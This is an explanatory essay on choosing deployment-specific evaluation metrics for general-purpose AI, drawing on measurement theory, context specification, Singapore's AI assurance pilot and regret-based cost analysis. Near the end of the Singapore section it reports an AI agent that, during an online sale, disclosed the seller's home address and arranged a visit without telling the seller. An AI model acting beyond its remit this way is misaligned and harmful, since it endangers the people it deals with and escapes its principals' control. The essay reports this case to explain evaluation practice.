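# Choosing evaluation metrics for AI models that serve many uses and populations

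## What changes when one model serves many uses

Evaluating an AI system means measuring how well it works and what harm it does, usually because somebody has to decide whether to release it, buy it, change it or switch it off. For most of the history of machine learning, the system being evaluated had one job, such as filtering spam or estimating whether a borrower would repay. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chat assistants, are built for many tasks, and companies put the same model into products that have little in common.

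Suppose a developer licenses one language model to three customers. A school gives it to pupils as a homework helper, a hospital uses it to condense radiology reports into a paragraph for the doctor on duty, and a company uses it to pick which job applicants a recruiter should call. Each of these is a deployment, meaning a particular product or workflow in which people use a model, with its own users, tasks, rules and surroundings. A wrong date does little harm in a practice history essay, but it can make an old scan look recent in a hospital summary or create a false gap in an applicant's work history.

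*Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that Rajeev Alur organised at the University of Pennsylvania. The participants, who came from quite different branches of AI, agreed that the same action may be a minor inconvenience in one setting and a catastrophic failure in another. Their example is a robot that spills water in a laboratory, compared with one that spills it in the home of a person who needs care.

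### One job or many

A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will default can describe the whole problem in advance. The inputs are the fields on its application form, the purpose is a forecast, and the people affected are its own applicants. The developer trains a model on some past loans and compares its forecasts for the rest with what those borrowers did. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, draw three consequences for testing a task-specific system like this. The training objective already determines what to measure. The evaluator can specify which inputs and uses the test has to cover. A second evaluator using the same data and calculation should get the same result.

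Very little of this carries over to a language model. Its developer first trains it to predict words in text, which is rarely what a customer wants from it, so evaluators can't take their target from the training objective. They choose broad abilities instead, such as reasoning or language understanding, and sample each one with a set of scenarios, typically multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. A collection of such scenarios is a benchmark. Someone then has to infer from the benchmark how well the model will do a particular job, and Wang and colleagues call that link "often quite tenuous". The questions often don't resemble the work people give the model. Customers also adapt the model after the test, by writing instructions for it (prompting) or by training it further on their own examples (fine-tuning), and the adapted versions can behave very differently on seemingly the same task.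 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that a model can reach the right answer to a multiple-choice question by a shortcut, which inflates its score.

A model with a single purpose can still be evaluated badly. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) includes the Epic sepsis model, a hospital warning system with one job, among its examples of failure. The model had done well in internal validation, yet it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. Its single purpose did make one check obvious, because outside researchers could count the missed cases in a real hospital without first arguing about what the system was for. For a general-purpose model, somebody has to work out the equivalent check for each use.

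General benchmarks are still useful for choosing candidate models. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) assumes a team has already shortlisted models from public rankings, then tests them inside a complete reference application. According to the paper, votes between pairs of chatbot answers help a team judge the quality of open-ended chat, but not whether a model will complete a database migration correctly.

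Researchers disagree about how useful it still is to test the model by itself. Wang and colleagues criticize California's vetoed bill S.B. 1047, which would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause critical harm. They think testing a model by itself almost unavoidably falls into the "framing trap", Selbst and co-authors' earlier term for assessing a technical component while leaving out the people and institutions around it. The argument is persuasive for the school, the hospital and the recruiter, where most of what can go wrong depends on who reads the output and what they do next. It is weaker for hazards that come from the model itself and are present wherever it is used. A model that can explain how to make a nerve agent can do so in all three products unless something stops it, and testing for that once, before the model is built into them, takes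 less work than testing three times. Wang and colleagues do accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.

### Model, application and deployment

It helps to distinguish the model, the application and the deployment. The model is the trained network, with a name and a version. The application is the software built around it, including standing instructions, documents the model can look up, filters, a length limit and a user interface. The deployment adds the people who use the application, the cases they bring to it and the rules they work under. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) draws part of this distinction by separating a system's identity from its "operational context", which covers the means of access, the settings, the extra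 tools and the computing budget during the test. If an evaluator doesn't report the operational context, readers can't tell whether a score belongs to the model alone or to an application built on it.

If the hospital summariser drops a recommendation for a follow-up scan, a doctor who opens the full report can notice the omission. The firm that built the application can check its logs and may find that its own length limit cut off the last line. The model's developer never sees the patient and, under many contracts, never sees the text either, so it learns of the failure only if someone reports it.

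The power to change things is split differently. The developer can retrain the model, alter what it refuses by default for every customer at once, or withdraw it. The application builder can rewrite the instructions, add a filter or fine-tune. The hospital can decide who reads the summaries, whether the full report stays on the screen beside them, and whether night staff should use the tool at all. (In practice the builder and the deployer are often the same organisation, and anyone with the skill and the hardware can retrain a model whose developer has published its weights.)

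The split between developer and customer mattered less for task-specific systems. According to Wang and colleagues, the two often built the system together and could both foresee how it might do harm. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee many of its eventual uses. Once another firm has fine-tuned the model and built it into a product, nobody can cleanly separate the two firms' contributions to determine which one caused a failure.

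### The working vocabulary

Evaluators need a few more terms to describe what they measure. The examples below all come from the three imaginary customers.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | A defined calculation that turns observations of a system into a number | The share of the homework helper's answers that match the teacher's answer key |
| Construct | The property that evaluators want a metric to capture | Learning, when the school compares pupils' unaided marks before and after a term with the helper |
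| Deployment | A particular product or workflow in which people use a model | The summariser as night-shift doctors use it in one emergency department |
| Base rate | The share of cases in which the condition of interest is present | 8%, if 80 of every 1,000 radiology reports call for an urgent follow-up |
| Threshold | The score above which a system acts | The hiring assistant forwards every applicant who scores above 70 |
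| Subgroup | A part of the affected population that evaluators examine separately | Applicants who took several years out of work to raise children |
| LLM judge | A language model that scores another system's outputs | A second model reads each summary beside the full report and marks what is missing |
| False refusal | Declining a request that the deployment permits | The homework helper won't explain to a history pupil how poison gas killed soldiers in 1915 |

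People mix up the first two most often. Carro and colleagues warn that practitioners who confuse a criterion with the metric that stands in for it can no longer ask whether the metric was appropriate. For example, a school that treats "matches the answer key" as the meaning of "helps pupils learn" has no way to discover that the two differ.

### Ninety-two per cent, three times

Suppose the developer reports that its model answers 92% of benchmark questions correctly, and assume, generously, that each customer tests its application on 1,000 of its own cases and also gets 92%. Any of the three could conclude little from these invented numbers.

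The school wants to know whether pupils learn. A pupil who copies every answer will hand in homework that is 92% correct but may be unable to do the next exercise alone. Mondal and Bhardwaj call mistaking assisted performance for lasting ability "temporal collapse". They define a system's usefulness as a person's capability after minus their capability before, so the result depends on what counts as "before". If the school compares pupils using the helper with the same pupils working unaided that day, it measures help in the moment. To measure learning, it has to compare what pupils could do before they ever used the helper with what they can do without it afterwards.

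In the hospital example, 80 of the 1,000 reports call for an urgent follow-up. If the hospital scores each summary on whether it correctly conveys the need for one, a summariser that never mentions follow-ups would score 92% while missing every urgent case. The hospital needs to know how many follow-ups the summaries miss and whether doctors catch them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study, covering more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models with strong benchmark results still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

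The recruiter's 1,000 applicants include 800 from one group and 200 from another. The assistant agrees with a panel of experienced recruiters on 760 of the first group and 160 of the second, or 920 in all. Its error rate is therefore 5% for the larger group and 20% for the smaller one. The company cannot see this difference from the total, or tell whether the assistant accepted unsuitable candidates or rejected suitable ones. The kind of error matters because a suitable candidate who never hears back is harmed much more than an unsuitable one who gets a phone call.

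Mondal and Bhardwaj sort 28 documented deployment cases into similar failures: metrics that are poor proxies for the real goal, short-term results that people mistake for lasting ones, and averages that hide a group for whom the system fails. Their position paper uses cases that illustrate its thesis, so it is good evidence that these failures occur in several fields but no evidence of how often. The arithmetic doesn't depend on how often they occur, though. Replacing accuracy with a better all-purpose metric wouldn't solve the problem either, because a count of missed follow-ups is of no use to the school.

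### The problem in two parts

An evaluation team therefore has to choose measures for each use and reduce harm in each use without causing harm in another. Choosing measures begins with context specification, which means turning what matters to the people in a deployment into defined constructs and observable signs.

The second job is harder than it sounds. If pupils have been getting the homework helper to discuss dangerous doses of sedatives, the developer might retrain the model to avoid sedative doses altogether. That would reduce the school's problem, but the hospital's summaries might start leaving out how much sedative a patient received before a scan. A filter inside the school's product wouldn't affect the hospital, but every school product built on the model would then need one, and some builders won't think to add it. On fairness, some even argue that no language model can be fair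 across all its uses at once.

The Singapore Conference on AI for the Global Good (SCAI) brought together 42 delegates over three days in December 2023 (Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information, 2023, *Global Experts Identify Critical Questions of AI Development & Deployment at SCAI*). They jointly produced a set of questions, which need not reflect any one participant's view, and the twelfth concerns safety evaluation (SCAI, 2023). The delegates wrote that developers and deployers were relying on simple metrics, such as the diversity of datasets, that were inadequate for detecting an increase in harm over the situation before the system arrived. They wanted costs and benefits broken down by sub-population. They also proposed that deployers obtain adequately tested components and report their users' problems to developers, who should then redesign. They asked who sets the benchmark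 of adequacy for each sector.

The first SCAI question is how to write specifications for open-ended tasks that stay close to the real work and capture more than average accuracy. The eleventh concerns adopters who take a use case that succeeded in one sector and apply it to their own without checking that it still fits. The delegates suggested that these adopters run a pilot, have independent researchers evaluate it as it runs, for example with a randomised controlled trial, and expand the programme only after learning from the pilot and the evaluation. They left open who should set the benchmarks for each sector, which is still the most relevant of these questions. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) observes that most public benchmarks still test underlying models and not deployed applications, so organisations keep building their own test suites and duplicating one another's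 effort.

The EU AI Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, but it attaches many duties to a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines "performance" as the ability to achieve that purpose, so nobody can state a system's performance before stating what it is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists CV-sorting software and exam scoring among high-risk uses. The hiring assistant is therefore high-risk, but a homework helper that only explains fractions probably isn't. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, would treat a system as high-risk if its provider markets it for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. They also note that a deployer who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, as might happen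 to a school that began grading exams with its homework helper.

Most of this is not yet in force. The National Law Review reports that a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for listed uses, including employment and education, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028, according to the October 2026 update of the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline. The technical standards that would help providers show compliance are also late. The European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management at AI providers.

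## Working out what to measure in a given deployment

Most sectors have no agreed benchmark, so the school, the hospital and the recruiter each have to decide what to measure. They will probably start from a word such as "helpful", "safe" or "fair", but people who all want a fair system can disagree about nearly everything that word covers. Political scientists have had the same trouble with "democracy" for decades. In 2001, the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier set out a way to turn a contested word into a number in stages. Wallach, Desai and colleagues adapted it for generative AI in *Position* (2025), arguing that evaluating these systems is a social science problem.

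### From a word to a number

Their version has four levels. The background concept is everything people mean by the word, including contradictory meanings. The systematized concept is one explicit definition that links the word to observable things. The instrument is whatever produces the scores, such as guidelines for human raters, a trained classifier or an LLM judge, plus the rule for combining the scores. The measurements are the scores.

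Evaluators turn the background concept into a definition by choosing among its meanings (systematization). They then build an instrument that follows the definition (operationalization) and run it on data (application). Wallach and colleagues add a fourth process, interrogation, in which evaluators check the instrument and its scores and go back to change whatever fails.

Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The team first chooses which groups to cover, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. It then searches social psychology and linguistics for patterns that researchers treat as demeaning, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, a variable whose value here is the number of times the pattern occurs in one output. If *n*₁ is the number of animal comparisons, *n*₂ the number of disease comparisons, and so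 on for all *k* patterns, the output's score is *n*₁ + *n*₂ + … + *n*ₖ. The unweighted sum is also part of the definition, and someone should choose it deliberately, because it treats a comparison to vermin as exactly as bad as a comparison to furniture.

The team decides who will do the counting only after that. Sociolinguists are good at recognising the patterns, and members of the groups know from experience how such text comes across. Crowdworkers cost less but may need more training. All of them need written guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and a pilot round to show where they disagree.

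AI researchers often don't define precisely what they are measuring. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs are two widely used tests of whether language models produce stereotypes. According to Wallach and colleagues, both describe stereotypes only loosely before asking crowdworkers for their judgement. The crowdworkers must then decide whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. Those who decide differently are measuring different things, but their answers are averaged together.

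A definition also needs a population, the full set of cases the number describes. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities, Risks* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) proposes writing every measurement task as one sentence with four gaps: measure the *amount* of a *concept* in *instances* from a *population*. For the homework helper, this might be "measure the share of finished answers given to pupils, in replies to homework questions, from 11-to-14-year-olds during term". If a team can't fill one of the gaps, it still has a decision to make.

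The population is hard to specify for a product that hasn't launched, because nobody has used it. Wallach and colleagues point out that the questions people ask another chatbot are an imperfect substitute, since what users type depends on the replies they have just received. Teams increasingly simulate users instead, and then have to show that the simulated users behave like real ones.

### An American definition in Britain

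When evaluators apply an American definition of toxic speech in Britain, a fault at any step in the measurement can produce the same inaccurate result. Suppose a British retailer buys a customer-service chatbot and a toxicity test from an American supplier, and the test finds that 0.2% of the chatbot's replies are toxic.

The fault may lie in the systematization. The supplier's definition covers the groups and insults that matter most in the United States, but not a reply that insults Irish Travellers. Raters can apply this definition perfectly and always agree with one another, yet still mark that reply as clean. Collecting more data won't help. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a more obvious example of a precise but useless definition, which counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus".

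Suppose the retailer rewrites the definition with British advisers but keeps the supplier's classifier, which learned from American posts. The classifier flags a reply about where customers can have a fag, because the everyday British word for a cigarette is an anti-gay slur in America. This is a failure of operationalization, since the definition is right but the classifier doesn't follow it. The retailer can detect it by asking British raters to label a few hundred replies and comparing their labels with the classifier's.

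Even after fixing the definition and the classifier, the retailer can still run the test on the wrong prompts. It might use prompts from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and present the result as what ordinary customers see. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that this is likely to vastly overestimate the problem. The retailer needs a different sample of prompts, because further work on the definition or the classifier won't correct the error.

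### Checking that the number means what people think

Validity is the degree to which a measurement supports the claim or decision people use it for. Wallach and colleagues describe seven kinds of evidence for it. Face, content and consequential validity are probably the easiest for a small team to assess.

Face validity is whether the definition and the instrument look reasonable to a reader. In the example of demeaning text, a colleague might read the list of patterns and notice that slurs are missing. This check is subjective, but it takes perhaps an hour, so there is little reason to skip it.

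A measurement has content validity if its definition covers the important parts of the concept and nothing else, and its instrument follows that definition. People with disabilities might object that the list leaves out calling them "inspirational", which a team looking for insults would easily miss because it sounds like a compliment. A software audit might find a bug that drops one indicator from the sum. The team needs different people to find these two faults, because a disability advocate is unlikely to read the code and an auditor has no particular reason to notice a missing pattern.

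Consequential validity concerns what happens because people measure something and act on the result. If a company blocks every output that scores high for demeaning text, it may also block a disabled user who wants help writing about abuse that strangers have shouted at them, even if the scores are accurate. The psychologist Samuel Messick, who proposed the idea in 1987, thought consequences fundamental to validity, though one could reasonably blame the blocking policy rather than the measurement. Either way, someone has to consider these consequences before the filter goes live.

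To check the other kinds of validity, evaluators mostly compare the scores with something outside the instrument. If scores for demeaning text rise and fall exactly with scores for general hostility, the instrument may only be detecting hostility. Wallach and colleagues admit that nobody can say definitively how much validity is enough, though they ask for stronger evidence when the stakes are high. They also want evaluators to check an instrument again whenever they move it to a new context, which happens nearly every time they use it on a general-purpose model.

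Writing a good definition is hard even for specialists. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could do it. Each definition was a sentence with gaps, such as "text that references some target group and conveys some hateful expression toward it", plus a list of defined values for each gap. The researchers had OpenAI's o3 model define hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy, both from a single prompt and through a group of AI agents that reviewed the literature, simulated a panel of experts and revised the draft. For comparison, the researchers converted definitions from earlier published work into the same format.

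One expert per concept then scored all three versions from 1 to 5. For hate-based rhetoric, every version scored 1 for clarity, including the human-derived one. For digital empathy, the single prompt scored 4, the human-derived version 2 and the group of agents 1. These scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now, because each concept had only one rater, both raters were co-authors, and newer models are much better than the one used. The low scores for the human-derived versions are more interesting, although the conversion may explain some of them.

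### Asking the people who will live with the system

The school still has to decide whether to measure finished answers or something else entirely. Chouldechova and colleagues concede that their framework doesn't help anyone formulate a measurement task or decide what to do with the result. Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) try to solve the first problem in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*. Their method, context specification, starts from what worries the people in a deployment.

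The evaluators first choose whom to consult. Holmes and colleagues would include people who influence the decision to adopt the system, and people who will use the evaluation's findings, be accountable for them or be affected by them. They would also include anyone who stands to gain or lose from the choice of criteria. In the hospital, that means at least the managers who buy the summariser, the doctors who rely on it, and patients. Patients are the easiest to leave out because they never see the product.

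The team next writes down what the system is for, its other foreseeable uses, and constraints such as staffing and time. It also gathers policies, process maps, logs and any legal duties, then uses interviews, workshops and surveys to learn what is missing from the documents. A language model can process a thousand pages of hospital policy and suggest topics for discussion, a use Holmes and colleagues accept. But it is unlikely to identify from those pages, for example, that night staff never open the full report because opening it takes four clicks. To learn about informal workarounds and time pressure, evaluators typically have to talk to people.

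The team then groups the worries, names a construct for each group, and proposes a way the system could produce the outcome people fear. Holmes and colleagues call this a linking mechanism. Finally, the team looks for signs that the mechanism is operating.

*CIRCLE* (Schwartz, Westling and colleagues, 2027) applies these steps to school leaders' and teachers' fear that a classroom chatbot will do people's thinking for them. The evaluators name the construct "over-reliance" and define it as teachers and students deferring their own decisions and judgements to the chatbot. They then narrow this to behaviour an observer could record, including changes in how people review the chatbot's content. For instance, a school might count how many generated worksheets a teacher edits before handing them out, in the first and tenth weeks of term.

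CIRCLE (Contextualize, Identify, Represent, Compare, Learn, Extend) is a six-stage plan for a whole evaluation. Evaluators first specify the context, then design the tests, run them, analyse the evidence, explain it to the people who have to act, and keep monitoring. They finish each stage with a document that the next stage starts from, so anyone can trace a metric back to the concern behind it.

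The opening stage produces the Context Brief, which names the people involved, the likely uses, the constraints and local habits, and the decisions the evidence must inform, such as whether to go ahead with a pilot. It also lists the linking mechanisms and the main uncertainties. For each piece of missing evidence, it records whether evaluators can get it by testing the software alone or have to watch people at work. A three-column table in the brief maps each worry to a construct and each construct to candidate indicators.

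### A rail operator hires controllers

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical publicly owned rail company. It has 1,000 employees and recruits Rail Operations Controllers, a safety-critical job, across 20 regions under time pressure. An outside supplier's tool ranks the applicants, and HR staff can ask a chatbot about each of them. The staff and managers have four questions, which Holmes and colleagues match to four constructs. The published example doesn't give a measure for each construct, so the measures in the last column below are only one possible set.

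| Question from the rail company | Construct | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tool saving time or creating rework? | Productivity | Staff hours per post filled, including time spent correcting the tool |
| Are employees over-relying on it and losing critical skills? | Over-reliance | Share of the tool's mistakes that screeners overturn |
| Is it shifting liability to frontline workers? | Accountability | Share of disputed decisions in which a screener took the blame for following the ranking |
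| Who consistently benefits, and who absorbs new risks? | Fairness and equity | Rates of wrongful rejection by group and region |

The most instructive question is the one about over-reliance. The sample Context Brief notes that HR staff may accept, override or escalate a ranking, and that they are already getting into the habit of trusting the top-ranked candidates. Its linking mechanism is that screeners rely on the ranking because they have no time to do otherwise. The brief's list of evidence the company still needs includes how often screeners override the tool, in which direction, and whether anybody records it.

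The override rate, though the obvious measure, would mislead the company, because a low rate can mean either that nobody is checking or that there was little to correct. Suppose screeners in two regions each review the tool's verdict on 500 applicants and overturn 10, a rate of 2% in both. A panel of experienced controllers then reviews the same applications. It finds that the tool was wrong about 50 applicants in the northern region and 10 in the southern region, and that the screeners in each region overturned 8 of those wrong verdicts. The northern screeners therefore caught 16% of the mistakes and missed 42, while the southern screeners caught 80% and missed 2. The company could learn this only from the panel's review, since the override rates were identical.

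The better measure costs more because the company has to pay for the panel and, if its software doesn't record overrides, for somebody to add that before the pilot starts. The panel also needs its own definition of a good controller. According to the brief, the tool's selection criteria may fit badly with the skills needed to manage disruption on the railway, and a panel using the same criteria would never notice. The override figures also don't show whether screeners are losing critical skills. To find out, the company would have to ask screeners to rank one batch of applicants before the tool arrives and another some months later, both without the tool.

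### What the method leaves open

Holmes and colleagues say that context specification doesn't produce final metrics. The rail company would have constructs and indicators but would still have to choose the exact calculation, the sample and the level at which it would abandon the tool. The method also doesn't settle whose wishes take priority when the people consulted want different things. HR may want faster shortlists while applicants want a second review of every rejection, and recording both wishes in a brief doesn't resolve the conflict. Holmes and colleagues acknowledge that office politics can limit what people will say, agree to or let anyone write down.

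The method also depends on decent internal documents, which many organisations don't have, and on staff who know how to run this kind of consultation. Schwartz and colleagues think the full CIRCLE programme may be beyond many individual teams and call for shared tools and support. A small school will not run quasi-experiments with large and diverse populations, but it could spend an afternoon filling in the four-gap sentence with three teachers. That would probably bring some of the benefit, though this is a guess.

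We don't know whether any of this leads to better decisions. The rail company is imaginary, and Holmes and colleagues list trials in real deployments as future work. Agarwal and colleagues ran an experiment, but they had experts grade definitions and didn't look at what anyone decided afterwards. A fair test would give two teams the same system to evaluate, one with a Context Brief and one without, and see which team had measured the problems that later turned up. For now, the case for context specification rests on argument. The argument is good, since a team that never asks about night staff can hardly measure what they do, but it doesn't show that a formal specification works better than a few sensible conversations.

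### Seventeen deployments in Singapore

The best public record of how organisations choose their measures comes from Singapore. In February 2025 the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Every application had to be live or being prepared for launch, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the underlying model.

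According to the AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot, each deployer first named the risks that mattered most to it. The most common was inaccuracy, including incomplete and unstable answers, which was named in 15 deployments. Breaches of rules specific to the use and unsafe content were named in nine each, and unfair bias in five. Some deployers worked through a long published list of AI risks, rating each for their own case. Others, including Changi Airport, started from what mattered to them and the people affected, an approach similar to context specification. The foundation found that this second approach was often faster, but deployers might have to justify their choices afterwards.

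Testers used simulated conversations or edge cases in ten deployments, test data made for the application in nine, red teaming in seven, and off-the-shelf benchmarks in only five. (The chart labels the benchmark bar "Classification or Recommendation", apparently by mistake, since benchmarking is the only one of the four methods left over.) Testers used benchmarks for risks that look similar everywhere, such as toxic content or insecure code, but no public benchmark could measure whether a chatbot had correctly quoted a company's internal documents.

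The metrics they chose instead have very little in common:

| Deployment | Main worry | Metric chosen |
|---|---|---|
| MIND Interview, candidate screening | Unfair bias | Impact ratios, which compare groups' selection rates, by sex, by race and by both together |
| Changi Airport, visitor chatbot | False refusals | Share of refused requests that turned out to be within the chatbot's remit and information |
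| Tookitaki, anti-money-laundering assistant | Inaccuracy | Presence and correctness of key entities (amounts, dates, names) and critical instructions in the text it writes |
| Standard Chartered, emails to wealthy clients | Inaccuracy and instability | Rate of invented or contradictory statements; similarity of drafts from the same inputs |
| Synapxe, public health assistant | Unsafe content | Points for how well it blocked requests outside its policy |

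Changi's metric shows how much the choice of denominator can matter. The airport worried about a chatbot refusing questions it can answer, and the metric is the share of refusals that are wrong. Suppose travellers ask 1,000 questions the chatbot can answer and it refuses 20 of them. It also correctly refuses 20 requests unrelated to the airport. Half of its refusals are wrong, so the metric is 50%, but a traveller with an answerable question has a 2% chance of being refused. If the chatbot then correctly refuses another 180 unrelated requests, the metric falls to about 9%, while the traveller's chance of being refused is still 2%. Both measures are legitimate, but the 2% is closer to the airport's original worry.

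The AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025) describes how Changi Airport turned its concerns about user safety, public trust and its reputation into tests. One testing firm, PRISM Eval, had a tool covering 17 categories of bad behaviour, and the airport picked six of them, such as hate and discrimination. This was a sensible way to save time, but it meant that the tool partly determined what counted as bad behaviour. The other firm, Guardrails AI, tested for invented answers, toxic speech and over-refusal in about 100 simulated conversations per topic. To catch invented answers, it split each reply into separate claims and checked each one against the airport's own information. It used a public detection model for toxic speech, which again raises the question of whose definition applies, because the airport serves visitors from all over the world.

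Two things that happened in the case study are common in such tests. The team changed its priorities halfway through, after the simulated conversations showed patterns it hadn't planned for. And after about 27,000 hostile prompts, nobody could say whether the chatbot had passed. PRISM Eval reported the average number of steps it took to get a bad reply, but the industry has no accepted threshold for "sufficiently robust", so the airport relied on its own expectations of quality.

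A deployer can also pick a metric whose name fits the deployment but whose definition doesn't. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an answer sticks to its source. Some versions require the source to support every statement, while others require only that the source not contradict any. If a summary says that the patient tolerated the procedure well, and the report doesn't mention this, the summary fails the first version and passes the second. Standard scores for summary quality may also give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps can make a summary of a colonoscopy report worthless however good the rest is.

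Changi General Hospital, which was testing a model that summarises medical reports, started by comparing the final output with an expert's version. Its tester, SoftServe, also checked the facts the model had extracted and ran them through the decision tree in the medical guideline to see whether they led to the right recommendation for the patient. When a summary is wrong, these checks let the hospital tell whether the model misread the report or misapplied the guideline.

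Most testers scored the outputs with human reviewers, LLM judges or both, and the LLM judges needed a lot of human checking. In the pilot report's text, 14 testers used LLM judges and 13 used human review, but its table reverses these counts. IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results, so the pilot is good evidence of what 17 willing organisations decided to measure but provides no evidence that their metrics predicted trouble or that any application became safer. Most tests used only a few hundred cases, and many pairs spent 50 to 100 hours in total over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 had difficulty finding or making suitable test data.

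### The sandbox that followed

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025 (OECD.AI, 2026). By May 2026 it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors (AI Verify Foundation, 2026). The latest 13 applications include a hiring agent, a chatbot that gives emotional support to children, and a voicebot that medical students use to practise empathy.

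Under the rules in the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), results stay confidential between the deployer and the tester, so readers can't learn how these systems performed. Participants do publish their metrics, the thresholds they used to tell good results from bad, and the difficulties they met. This information is still useful, because Changi Airport lacked such thresholds. The lessons so far are about practice, such as the AI Verify Foundation's conclusion from the sandbox that teams can't copy and paste guardrails (the checks around a model that block or change its inputs and outputs) from one context to another.

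IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) contains voluntary guidelines that draw on the pilot and on comments from more than 60 companies. A second kit, for AI agents that use tools and carry out tasks, followed in October 2026. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) reports that this kit advises testers to examine what an agent does throughout a task as well as the final output. One example IMDA's chief executive gave at the launch was an agent that, while handling an online sale, gave the buyer the seller's home address and arranged a visit without telling the seller. The agent would have passed a test that only checked whether the sale went through.

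## Matching the metric to the decision and the cost of errors

A team that knows what worries people still has to decide exactly what to calculate. This is easiest when a system's output leads to a yes-or-no action, such as a filter blocking a message or a recruiter calling an applicant. Such a system can make only two kinds of error, acting when it shouldn't and failing to act when it should, and there is a well-developed theory of how to weigh them against each other.

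Suppose a supplier sells two versions of a program that flags chat messages whose writers may be at risk of suicide or self-harm, so that a person can step in. Flag A catches 95% of at-risk messages but also flags 20% of harmless ones. Flag B catches only 70% of at-risk messages but flags just 2% of harmless ones. One potential customer runs a crisis line, where one message in five comes from someone at risk and a false alarm takes a counsellor a few minutes. Another runs a school's homework helper, where one message in a hundred comes from someone at risk and a false alarm means that a teacher takes a child out of class and perhaps phones the parents.

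### Regret

Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, judge a system like this by its regret, the average cost of its errors compared with perfect decisions. Their cost model comes from a 1922 paper on weather warnings. Acting always costs something, and failing to act on a real case costs more. Call the first cost, as a fraction of the second, *c*. A false alarm then costs *c*, because somebody acted for nothing. A miss costs 1 − *c*, because the service suffers the full loss but saves the cost of acting. If *p* is the base rate, FPR the share of harmless messages that the program flags and FNR the share of at-risk messages that it misses, then

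regret = *c*(1 − *p*)FPR + (1 − *c*)*p* FNR

Suppose the crisis line chooses *c* = 0.05, which makes a miss as bad as 19 false alarms, and the school chooses *c* = 0.2, which makes a miss as bad as four. Of 1,000 messages to the crisis line, 200 come from people at risk. Flag A misses 10 of them and raises 160 false alarms, so its regret per message is (10 × 0.95 + 160 × 0.05) / 1,000 = 0.0175. Flag B raises 16 false alarms but misses 60 people, so its regret is 0.0578. In the school, 100 of every 10,000 messages come from pupils at risk. Flag A catches 25 more of these than Flag B does, but it raises 1,980 false alarms instead of 198.

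| Deployment and option | Regret (lower is better) | Accuracy | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis line, Flag A | 0.0175 | 83.0% | 0.69 | 87.5% |
| Crisis line, Flag B | 0.0578 | 92.4% | 0.79 | 84.0% |
| Crisis line, flag nobody | 0.1900 | 80.0% | 0 | 50.0% |
| Homework helper, Flag A | 0.0400 | 80.2% | 0.09 | 87.5% |
| Homework helper, Flag B | 0.0064 | 97.7% | 0.38 | 84.0% |
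| Homework helper, flag nobody | 0.0080 | 99.0% | 0 | 50.0% |

Flag B is more accurate than Flag A in both places, but a crisis line that chose Flag B for its accuracy would miss six times as many people as it would with Flag A. In the school, flagging nobody is the most accurate option. It also has a fifth of Flag A's regret, so installing Flag A would be considerably worse than doing nothing. Flag B also has the higher F1 in both places. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of at-risk messages caught. Flag A has the higher balanced accuracy in both, which is the average of the success rates on at-risk and harmless messages. The crisis line would therefore choose the wrong flag if it relied on accuracy or F1, and the school would if it relied on balanced accuracy.

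Flags A and B could be the same model with two different thresholds. Suppose the model gives each message a probability of being at-risk and is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the messages it scores at 0.3 are at-risk. For a message with probability *s*, the expected loss is *c*(1 − *s*) from flagging it and (1 − *c*)*s* from leaving it alone. Flagging has the lower expected loss exactly when *s* is greater than *c*, so the best threshold is *c*. The crisis line should flag everything above 0.05 and the school everything above 0.2. The base rate doesn't appear in this rule because a calibrated probability already reflects it.

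### What costs the usual metrics stand for

At *c* = ½, regret is half the share of messages that the program gets wrong, so accuracy is 1 minus twice the regret. A team that chooses by accuracy is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that overlooking a suicidal person is exactly as bad as wasting a counsellor's time. Flores and colleagues give the example of criminal sentencing, where choosing by accuracy means treating wrongful imprisonment and wrongful release as equally bad.

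Medical statisticians prefer net benefit, which allows unequal costs:

net benefit = *p* TPR − (1 − *p*)FPR × *c*/(1 − *c*)

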